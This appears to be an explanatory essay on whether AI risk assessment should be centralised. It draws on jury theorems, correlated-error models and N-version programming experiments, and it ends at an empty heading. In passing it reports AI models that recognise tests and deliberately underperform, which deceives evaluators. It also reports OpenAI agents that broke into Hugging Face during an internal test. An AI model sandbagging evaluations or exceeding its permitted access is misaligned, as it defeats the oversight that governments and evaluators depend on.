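# Centralised and distributed scientific assessment of AI risk

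## What assessment, evaluation and centralisation mean

Governments rely on scientific advice to understand what advanced AI systems can do and what harm they could cause. Some of this advice comes from people who test the systems, and some from people who summarise the test results together with other research. A given part of this work is centralised when one body does it for everyone, and distributed when several bodies each do it.

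As of late 2026, five kinds of adviser assess AI risk. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to review the science regularly. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, and its next annual report is to inform a meeting of governments in May 2027. The *International AI Safety Report* originated in a mandate that governments gave at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from over 100 experts. National institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and cooperate in an international network. Private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test systems and investigate incidents from outside government.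 Developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test their own models and publish results.

These advisers read one another's work and sometimes use one another's tests, so a government that hears the same warning from all five may have five independent pieces of evidence or only one, repeated. An international assessment body could increase or reduce the number of independent pieces. Working out which it would do requires distinguishing several things that the phrase "expert advice" covers.

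An *evaluation* is first-hand testing of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, in which somebody sets the system a task and records what it does. A *scientific assessment* is a structured expert review of existing research, written to inform governments. The experts weigh evaluations against other studies. Bengio and colleagues call their report a synthesis of existing research, which is an assessment in this sense.

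Assessment and evaluation are both distinct from regulation. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "science-policy interface" for institutions that synthesise evidence for policymakers without prescribing policy. It traces the UN's model to a committee on the effects of atomic radiation that the General Assembly set up in 1955. The committee reviews the science of radiation exposure and leaves safety standards to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper credits this separation with preserving trust in the committee's findings amid geopolitical tension. The UN's AI panel works under a similar restriction, and its mandate also excludes military uses of AI.

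### How a test result reaches a minister

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to it, according to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated network on which an attacker has to chain many steps together. The institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a whole corporate network, and the testers estimate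 that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

From this result, the testers could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Their range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm.

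Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told the country's business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They added an estimate that the capabilities of leading models double every four months, compared with every eight months previously, a figure that does not appear in the institute's account of the Mythos test. They left out the caveat about defended systems. The following week Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, passed the finding on to operators of essential services. Its *Letter to operators of an essential service* describes the model as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, but also calls this a clear escalation. Both descriptions come from the same evaluation, though "substantially" and "incrementally"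 are hard to reconcile.

The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also relies on the institute's work. Its paper *The AI Security Landscape* bases its case that AI agents can now perform complex cyber tasks on Mythos's perfect score on the public benchmark CyBench and on the performance of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on a cyber range built by the UK institute.

The test result reached ministers without going through a scientific assessment. The most recent assessment, the February edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, was two months old. It stated that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Three completions in ten attempts on an undefended network do not strictly refute this, because three in ten is not reliable.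 But a minister relying only on that statement in April would have had little reason to expect that a model could finish such an attack at all.

In July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave a page and a half to the cyber abilities of Mythos and similar models, with examples such as a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. It cited Anthropic's announcement as its source on the defensive programme around the launch. That passage does not mention the institute's range. Governments therefore heard about Mythos from a national institute through ministers, and from the developer through the UN.

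A later case shows evidence passing from first-hand work through a synthesis to political leaders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that plan and act over many steps, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. METR counted about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In September the UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident, and dpa-AFX's news report on the brief, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, repeats both figures. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, endorsed the brief the same day.

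Syntheses also reach officials in less public ways. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated crisis that the organisers had based on the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Five steps that one body or many can perform

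Five steps lead from a developer's model to what a minister says about it: getting access to the system, testing it, choosing the methods, synthesising the results and making a public statement. In *centralised assessment*, one body performs a given step for everyone. In *distributed assessment*, several bodies each perform that step. The definitions apply to one step at a time because an arrangement can centralise some steps and not others.

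| Step | What happened with Mythos Preview | What full centralisation would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Anthropic decided who could use the model and let the UK institute in early | One body receives new models on behalf of all governments |
| Testing | The UK institute and Anthropic each ran tests | One laboratory runs the tests and everyone else reads the results |
| Choice of methods | The institute built its own range; CyBench was open to any tester | One body fixes the list of tests for all testers |
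| Synthesis | One team of reviewers had reported in February, and the UN panel reported in July | One team reviews the research for all governments |
| Public statement | Two ministers, Ofcom, the industry forum and the UN panel each chose their own words | One body issues a single agreed text |

People most often compare the UN's AI panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which centralises the last two steps. According to Velasco and colleagues, experts review the published research, and 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Many separate groups do the underlying research.

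AI is closer to the reverse, with many bodies making public statements and a few companies holding much of the control over the early steps. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the companies being evaluated largely design the methods used in safety evaluations, and government experts see mainly the test data that developers choose to share. This concentration among developers arose without anyone founding a central institution, so a debate about centralising AI assessment will miss it if it considers only the international bodies.

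*Parallel assessment* means that two or more bodies judge the same question before seeing each other's conclusions. A step can be distributed among several bodies without being parallel, as the synthesis of AI research is today. Two international teams do it, but the UN panel's July report repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report* of February, and Yoshua Bengio chairs one team and co-chairs the other.

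The UN panel's members affirm "broad" agreement with their report, but under its disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this which points a member rejected, or why. *Recorded dissent*, a minority view printed with the majority's conclusion, would supply that information even where one body controls the text.

### Why centralisation is a matter of degree

The vocabulary comes from research on international institutions. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) define centralisation as placing the governance of an issue under the authority of a single umbrella body. They use "fragmentation" for a patchwork of international organisations that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. They concede that these terms are loaded, since "decentralisation" tends to sound attractive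 and "fragmentation" does not, though both may describe the same arrangement.

Their subject is governance, which includes making and enforcing rules. An assessment body has no such authority, so for scientific advice the question is who does the work. Their point that centralisation lies on a spectrum applies equally to assessment. World trade is highly, though not entirely, centralised under the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of partly overlapping agreements cover the environment.

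AI assessment can be centralised along more than one dimension. A body that only synthesises research centralises less than one that also prescribes the tests. A single step can also be partly centralised. For example, national institutes might agree on a *common core*, a set of tests that every participating evaluator runs in the same way, alongside tests of its own. The choice of methods would remain mostly distributed if the core made up two tests out of twenty, but would be effectively centralised if it made up eighteen, even though the members would be the same and the founding document could be too.

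### Number, institutional independence and independence of errors

People who call for "more independent evaluation" may want a larger *number* of evaluators, *institutional independence* (freedom from control by the governments or companies with a stake in the result), or *independence of errors* (meaning that one evaluator's mistake does not make another's more likely).

Official descriptions of the new bodies mostly concern institutional independence. In its press release on the July report, the United Nations said the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. Such independence can be partial. Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that the UK institute gives government an "independently verified" picture of AI capabilities. The institute is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that Kendall heads. The *International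 AI Safety Report*'s writers had full discretion over its content, but IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the UK Government commissioned the report and the UK institute provides its secretariat.

Scientists who are independent of governments and companies do not necessarily make independent errors. Forty such scientists will all make the same mistake if they trust the same faulty study.

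Suppose that ten national institutes, each free of outside control, run the same benchmark on the same model. Together they can estimate the model's success rate more precisely than one institute could. The UK institute's result on its range was three successes in ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. If ten institutes made ten attempts each and counted thirty successes in total, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%. Ten teams would also be likely to notice if one of them had set up the software wrongly.

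But all hundred attempts would take place on a network without defenders. If that makes the range easier than a real company's network, every institute will overstate the danger, and their agreement won't reveal the mistake. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which a single fault, such as a shared flawed test, misleads several evaluators at once. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists other faults that could have the same effect. A model may have memorised a benchmark's published answers during training, which would inflate its score for every tester. It may also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability, in which case ten institutes would report the same falsely reassuring result.

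Suppose a single institute applies ten unrelated methods. These include setting puzzles, attacking a defended range, hunting for flaws in working software, examining the model's internal activations and studying incident reports after release. *Evaluation diversity* is the degree to which evaluators differ in data, methods and assumptions so that they tend to make different mistakes. It is normally a property of a group, but this one institute has a good deal of it. If the model had memorised the answers to a public benchmark, for example, its score would be unreliable but the incident reports would be unaffected. When methods with such different weaknesses agree, a shared error is a less likely explanation.

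The institute's pre-release methods all depend on one developer's permission. If the developer supplies a version that differs from the one it later sells, all the pre-release results will describe the wrong model. The same managers interpret every result and decide what to publish, and a minister who wanted a softer conclusion would need to pressure only one organisation.

The *effective number* of assessments expresses this loss as the number of fully independent assessments that would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. It depends on the question. The ten institutes may be worth nearly ten independent assessments for finding out what the model scores on the benchmark, but little more than one for finding out whether it could break into a well-defended company. On the second question, the single institute with ten methods could easily be worth more than the ten institutes.

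## When several assessments are more reliable than one

How much a government gains from another assessor depends on how often the assessors make the same mistakes and on how the government uses their reports. It might follow the majority, average the estimates, or act as soon as any assessor raises an alarm, and shared mistakes cause different harm in each case.

### Following the majority

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. His jury theorem assumes that every member has the same probability p of voting correctly and that the members' errors are independent. If p is above one half, the group becomes more likely to decide correctly as it grows, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty. If p is below one half, adding members makes a correct decision less likely, so the best jury is a single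 person.

If several institutes each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a model can carry out some attack, and their errors are independent, the majority of three will be right 78% of the time, the majority of five 84% and the majority of eleven 92%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the theorem's assumption of voter independence "notoriously violated" and say it leads to the conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove an alternative theorem in which large crowds can be wrong but are still more reliable than small groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, even the claim that larger groups are more reliable is controversial, and some rival theorems imply that a group of limited size is best.

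Now suppose all the institutes in the example use the same test, which is misleading in one case out of ten. Each institute is right 80% of the time when the test is sound, but only 20% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, a single institute is right in 74% of cases, a majority of five in 85% and a majority of eleven in 89%. Adding more institutes cannot raise this above 90%, because the majority of a large group is almost always wrong when the test is misleading.

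If the sound and misleading cases are treated separately, the institutes err independently within each group. But in the misleading cases each institute is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates Condorcet's premise about competence. This is one form of the tension between voters' independence and their competence that Dietrich and Spiekermann call fundamental in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*.

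### Averaging correlated estimates

Many assessments produce a number, such as the probability that a model can complete an attack, and a government can average these numbers. Suppose n institutes each make an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is neither too high nor too low on average over many cases. Each estimate has variance s², which is its average squared error. The errors of any two estimates have correlation r, which is 0 if they have no linear relation and 1 if they are identical.

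The variance of the sum of the estimates contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m independent estimates (r = 0) would have a variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the effective number, m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Ten institutes are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, and to 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5.

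| Correlation r | 5 institutes | 10 institutes | 100 institutes | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling exists because each institute's error has a part shared by all the institutes and a part of its own. Averaging cancels out the separate parts but not the shared part, whose variance is rs². A government with ten institutes at a correlation of 0.5 would gain almost nothing from founding ten more, since the effective number would rise only from 1.8 to 1.9. If the existing ten changed their methods enough to bring the correlation down to 0.3, the number would rise to 2.7. Climate scientists have used the same idea to ask how many independent models their large collections of related models amount to.

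The formula assumes that the estimates are unbiased, so it leaves out any constant bias, such as the one that a test network without defenders could give every institute. Averaging does not reduce this bias, and the effective number can be high even when every estimate is wrong in the same direction.

### What disagreement reveals

A government usually has to judge its advisers before it knows the truth. What it can observe is how much they disagree, and there is an exact relation between disagreement and error:

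squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the estimates

Here the spread is the average squared difference between the estimates and their own mean. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) derived the identity for groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged, and the social scientist Scott Page later popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem. The proof is short. Each estimate's error is its difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the group, the cross term vanishes because differences from a mean add up to zero.

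Suppose the true success rate of an attack is 40%, and three institutes estimate 20%, 30% and 55%. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 225, which average about 242. Their average squared distance from their mean of 35% is about 217. The difference, 25, is the squared error of the mean, which is off by 5 points.

More disagreement among a government's advisers helps only if the individual estimates do not get worse by the same amount. If the third institute had estimated 85% instead of 55%, the spread would have nearly quadrupled, to about 817, but the average squared error would have risen by the same number of points. The mean would have been 45%, still off by 5 points. The identity also does not guarantee that the average will beat the best adviser, since it compares the average only with the typical one.

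The relation is more useful as a warning that when advisers disagree widely, some of them must be badly wrong. A squared error cannot be negative, so the advisers' average squared error must be at least as large as their spread. Advisers who agree closely may still all have the same error, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out about their networks.

They also tested whether more disagreement within a group can make up for weaker members. Five networks learned a simple function from 200 examples, with a different 40 held back from each. The group's error was the same as when every network used all 200, so the added disagreement offset the lost data. In other set-ups, though, holding data back could help or hurt. The result was clearer in a further experiment, where networks learned faster when each new example came from the point where they disagreed most than when examples were chosen at random.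 For a government with several evaluators, the equivalent would be to focus the next round of testing where their results conflict.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

Averaging several assessments works well for estimating a quantity, but one evaluator may find a dangerous capability that the others overlook. If a government acts whenever any evaluator reports a hazard, it will miss a hazard only when every evaluator does.

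If five evaluators each miss a hazard 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will miss it 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If there is instead a 10% chance that all five rely on a test that cannot detect the hazard, and each independently misses it 22% of the time otherwise, each evaluator's overall miss rate is still about 30%. But all five now miss the hazard about 10% of the time, roughly forty times as often, and checking any single evaluator's record would not reveal the change.

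Two independent evaluators would both miss it 9% of the time, so the five give slightly less protection than two independent ones would. The correlation between the five evaluators' misses is only about 0.26, for which the averaging formula gives an effective number of 2.5. There can thus be a substantial chance that all the evaluators fail at once even when the correlation between pairs of them looks modest. Adding any number of evaluators who used the same test would not bring the chance that all of them miss it below 10%.

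More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and these mistakes are independent, at least one of five evaluators will flag a harmless model 23% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 models are hazardous, a government that acts on any alarm would investigate about 215 harmless ones. Four alarms in five would be false, and officials might well start to ignore them.

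Requiring two alarms before acting would cut the false-alarm rate to 2.3%. It would also raise the rate of missed hazards, to 3.1% if the evaluators' misses are independent and to about 11% if they might all be using a test that cannot detect the hazard. Changing the number of alarms required trades missed hazards for false alarms, but whatever the number, the evaluators will miss any hazard that none of their tests can detect.

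### One large team or five small ones

The discussion so far has left out the cost of extra evaluators. Money and skilled people are scarce, so a country or group of countries has to choose between one strong institute and several weaker ones.

Suppose a large team's estimate has an error variance of s², and the estimates of five small teams each have twice that. If the correlation between any two small teams' errors is r, the variance of their average is 2s²(1 + 4r)/5, which is below s² only if r is less than 0.375. The average would have 40% of the large team's variance if the errors were independent, but 120% if their correlation were 0.5, in which case the government would do better to pool the money into one large team.

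The result depends heavily on how much quality the small teams lose. If their error variance were three times the large team's, they would be more accurate together only if the correlation between their errors were below about 0.17. If it were five times as large, they would be more accurate only if their errors tended to offset one another. The last case applies when precision depends only on the quantity of data. One laboratory that runs 500 attempts at a task then learns as much as five that run 100 each, so dividing the budget gains nothing.

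When a large team reaches diminishing returns because its remaining errors come from its assumptions, which more data will not remove, a second team may be a better use of money than more work by the first. Software debugging offers some evidence that diminishing returns are common. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain that testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. They cite an analysis of large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

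### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers were among the first to test whether people who work separately make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. Airbus used a two-version form to control the slats and flaps of the A310 airliner, where the system disconnects if the programs disagree. The cost of writing each program several times kept the method mostly within safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new experiments now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

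Some advocates of multi-version programming assumed that versions written by separate teams would fail independently. If they did, two programs that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together only once in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine a specification originally from an aerospace company. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students knew the programs were meant to be independent and were told not to discuss the work with one another. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each was given a different set so that the test would not filter out the same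 faults from all of them. Nine programs came from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Using programs from two universities did not prevent shared faults, as the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both.

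Some of these faults were subtle errors of reasoning. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. The programmer with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with others.

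Redundancy still improved reliability on average. The average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been roughly one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues point out that reliability varied widely around these averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Adding two ordinary programs to one of the best and taking a vote would have made the result less reliable than using the best program alone.

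### The critics' case

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly complained that the students had worked too casually. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted, that 200 test cases were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. Their own experiment at UCLA had used a 64-page specification and six programming languages. The UCLA researchers removed 82 faults from the six programs before acceptance, and found only one identical pair among them.

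Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 cases were an entry check on programs the students had already tested. The average failure rate of their programs was far below the 27% in one of Kelly's experiments, though they conceded his inputs might have been deliberately difficult. They said their specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, which they thought made the programs differ mainly in syntax.

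They also objected that counting identical faults was the wrong measure. A voting system breaks down when several programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason, and many of the joint failures in their data came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. They found no sign in the published papers that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence.

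Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of independence. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, later ran the same kind of analysis on 20 programs from four universities and published it as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to the reply, this analysis also rejected independence, though groups of three programs failed about a thirtieth as often as single programs. The critics were right that the programs were small and written by students. Nobody had shown that professionals working on large systems would share errors to the same degree, and Knight and Leveson claimed their result only for the problem they had set.

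### Why separate teams fail together

Programs with unrelated faults can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this by considering all the programs that competent teams might write to a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, which measures the input's difficulty.

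If two teams work in complete isolation, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on an input drawn at random is the average of θ² over all inputs, and by the definition of variance:

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence would predict. Because a variance cannot be negative, the actual rate is always at least that high, and failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. This is true even if the teams share no information.

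In AI evaluation, hazards can take the place of inputs. Suppose one hazard in ten is hard to find, and a typical evaluation team misses 80% of hard hazards and 10% of easy ones. Each team then misses 17% of hazards overall. Two teams working in isolation both miss a hazard 7.3% of the time, compared with 2.9% if their misses were independent. Five teams all miss a hazard 3.3% of the time, compared with 0.014%. If one team has missed a hazard, the probability that it is a hard one rises from 10% to 47%, and the probability that a second team also missed it rises from 17% to 43%.

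The model also implies that adding versions has limited benefit. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a majority vote needs seventeen versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. On inputs where more than half of all teams fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely, as in Condorcet's theorem when p is below one half. With some mixtures of easy and hard inputs, seven versions do better than any larger number.

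### Deliberately different methods

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that all teams draw on the same population of methods, so that what is hard for one is hard for the rest. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and D. R. Miller dropped that assumption. As Littlewood and colleagues explain in their later review, teams using method A have their own difficulty function θ_A, and teams using method B have θ_B. The chance that one team of each kind fails on the same input becomes:

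chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair is then more reliable than it would be if the methods failed independently.

Suppose half of all hazards show in a model's behaviour, while the other half stay hidden because the model recognises tests. Teams that test behaviour miss 5% of the visible hazards and 35% of the hidden ones. Teams that examine the model's internal activations miss 35% of the visible hazards and 5% of the hidden ones, so either kind of team misses 20% overall. Two behavioural teams will both miss a hazard 6.25% of the time, compared with 4% if their misses were independent and 1.75% for one team of each kind. Every team misses 20% of hazards on its own, so the difference between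 the pairs comes entirely from whether the two teams tend to miss the same kind of hazard.

Real methods may not complement each other so neatly. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in a different experiment, which the review calls rather contrived. According to the review, it is doubtful that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. It is safer to claim only that, among methods of equal average quality, mixing them should give fewer joint failures than repeating one, even if some positive correlation remains. With five teams and three such methods, splitting the teams two, two and one is better than splitting them three, one and one.

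Using better methods can matter more than using different ones. If method B is much worse than method A, two teams using A may miss fewer hazards than one team using A and another using B. But two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can together miss fewer hazards than the two best methods. To choose between such combinations, a government would need to know what kinds of hazard each method misses, which an overall accuracy score does not show.

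These advantages also depend on one success being enough. Littlewood and colleagues warn that under majority voting, using different methods can make a group worse. Suppose an assessment uses three methods, which all detect the same 40% of hazards, and each method also detects a different 20% that the other two miss. Each method alone misses 40% of hazards. A government that acts on any alarm misses none, but one that waits for two methods to agree misses 60%, which is worse than relying on any single method. An assessment that reports only what most of its experts accept can therefore discard the findings it brought different experts together to obtain.

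Measuring how often evaluators fail together is hard, especially for rare disasters. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that at the reliability expected of life-critical systems, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. AI evaluators face a harder problem than aircraft engineers because they have few cases with known answers that would show what they missed.

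Keeping teams apart can also make shared mistakes harder to catch. Airbus later used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separating the versions would have meant restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise have appeared in every version.

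## How sharing findings changes what research groups conclude

Boeing's engineers kept in contact because separate teams cannot correct one another's mistakes. AI evaluators face a similar choice about whether to share results. Institutes that do may catch each other's errors, but one misleading result may also lead all of them to abandon a useful line of work. Philosophers and economists have modelled this trade-off, and social scientists have tested parts of it in experiments with volunteers.

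### Why a community gains from divided effort

Scientists who all weigh the evidence correctly will tend to choose the same method. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argues that this can be bad for the community. He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and can use either X-ray crystallography or building toy models by guesswork. They agree that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so they all use it, and they never find the structure if only model-building can reveal it.

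Kitcher gives each method a ceiling p, the chance that it would succeed with unlimited effort. In one version of his model, n people using a method have a chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)) of solving the problem, so each extra person adds less than the last, and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, which means that the community's chance is the sum of the two. With N people in all, the best number to put on the better method is:

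n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

This is below N whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Dividing the work is therefore worthwhile if the community is large, if the methods respond quickly to effort, or if their ceilings are close.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, the ceilings are 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building, and k is 0.1. If everyone uses crystallography, the community has a 52% chance of success. If seven of them build models instead, the chance rises to 59%, but each of those seven would be using a method they consider worse.

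Kitcher's solution relies on scientists' ambition. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, a chemist may have a better chance with the less crowded method. In the example, two of the twenty would switch to model-building, after which nobody could improve their chance by switching. The community's chance of finding the structure would then be 56%, so the prize would produce about half of the possible improvement.

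Incentives can fail completely when a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose 100 chemists have methods with the same ceilings, and each method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling. By Kitcher's formula for such cases, each chemist has a 0.6% chance of the prize if all 100 use crystallography, while one who switched to model-building alone would have a 0.1% chance. Nobody switches, although dividing the community would raise its chance of success from 60% to 90%. If a laboratory of ten switched together, each member would have a chance of about 0.8%, which is why Kitcher sees some value in laboratory directors who can decide for their staff. A national institute can likewise commit a whole team to an unpopular method.

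Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens explains the rule as a way to allocate effort among research programmes to society's benefit. The rule works best when a second success adds little to the first.

Repeating a safety test is valuable because the second result checks the first. Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever reports a finding first, systematically discourages replication, and that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. Competition between AI institutes could therefore encourage them to look for new hazards, with too few repeating one another's tests.

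### How shared results can end a line of research

Kitcher's scientists divide their efforts because they want to win a prize. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, considers scientists who always pursue the method they think best and choose differently only because they have seen different results.

In his example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They initially put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both experiments happen to come out slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

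The four researchers share the results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which lowers their probabilities to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Since all are below one half, everyone returns to the old treatment. Further work on the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not seen her colleague's result, her probability would have fallen only to 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

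The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats these steps over many rounds. Researchers begin with random beliefs. In each round they use the method they favour, observe their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs. A simulation ends when everyone has returned to the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

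Zollman compared three networks of researchers, running 10,000 simulations for each group size. In the cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel adds one researcher at the centre, connected to everyone. In the complete network, all researchers see each other's results. Groups in the cycle reached the truth most often and groups in the complete network least often, but those in the complete network were by far the fastest when they succeeded. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers and again found that networks with fewer connections were generally slower and more reliable.

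Sparse networks are more reliable because a chance run of poor results influences fewer researchers. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed method in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. When only one researcher was still trying the new method, a highly connected network was almost three times as likely as a sparse one to have abandoned it by the next round.

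Bala and Goyal showed that in an infinite population, a few researchers whom everyone watches can mislead the whole community. In Zollman's model, the harm comes from everyone reacting to the same evidence at once. The complete network, which has no centre, did worse than the wheel, and Zollman found that unequal connections did not predict failure. Open exchange among equal institutes can therefore cause this harm as easily as a central panel can.

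The history of stomach ulcers resembles the model. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from over 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible species poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize in 2005 for establishing the bacteria's role in ulcers.

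### A narrow range of hard problems

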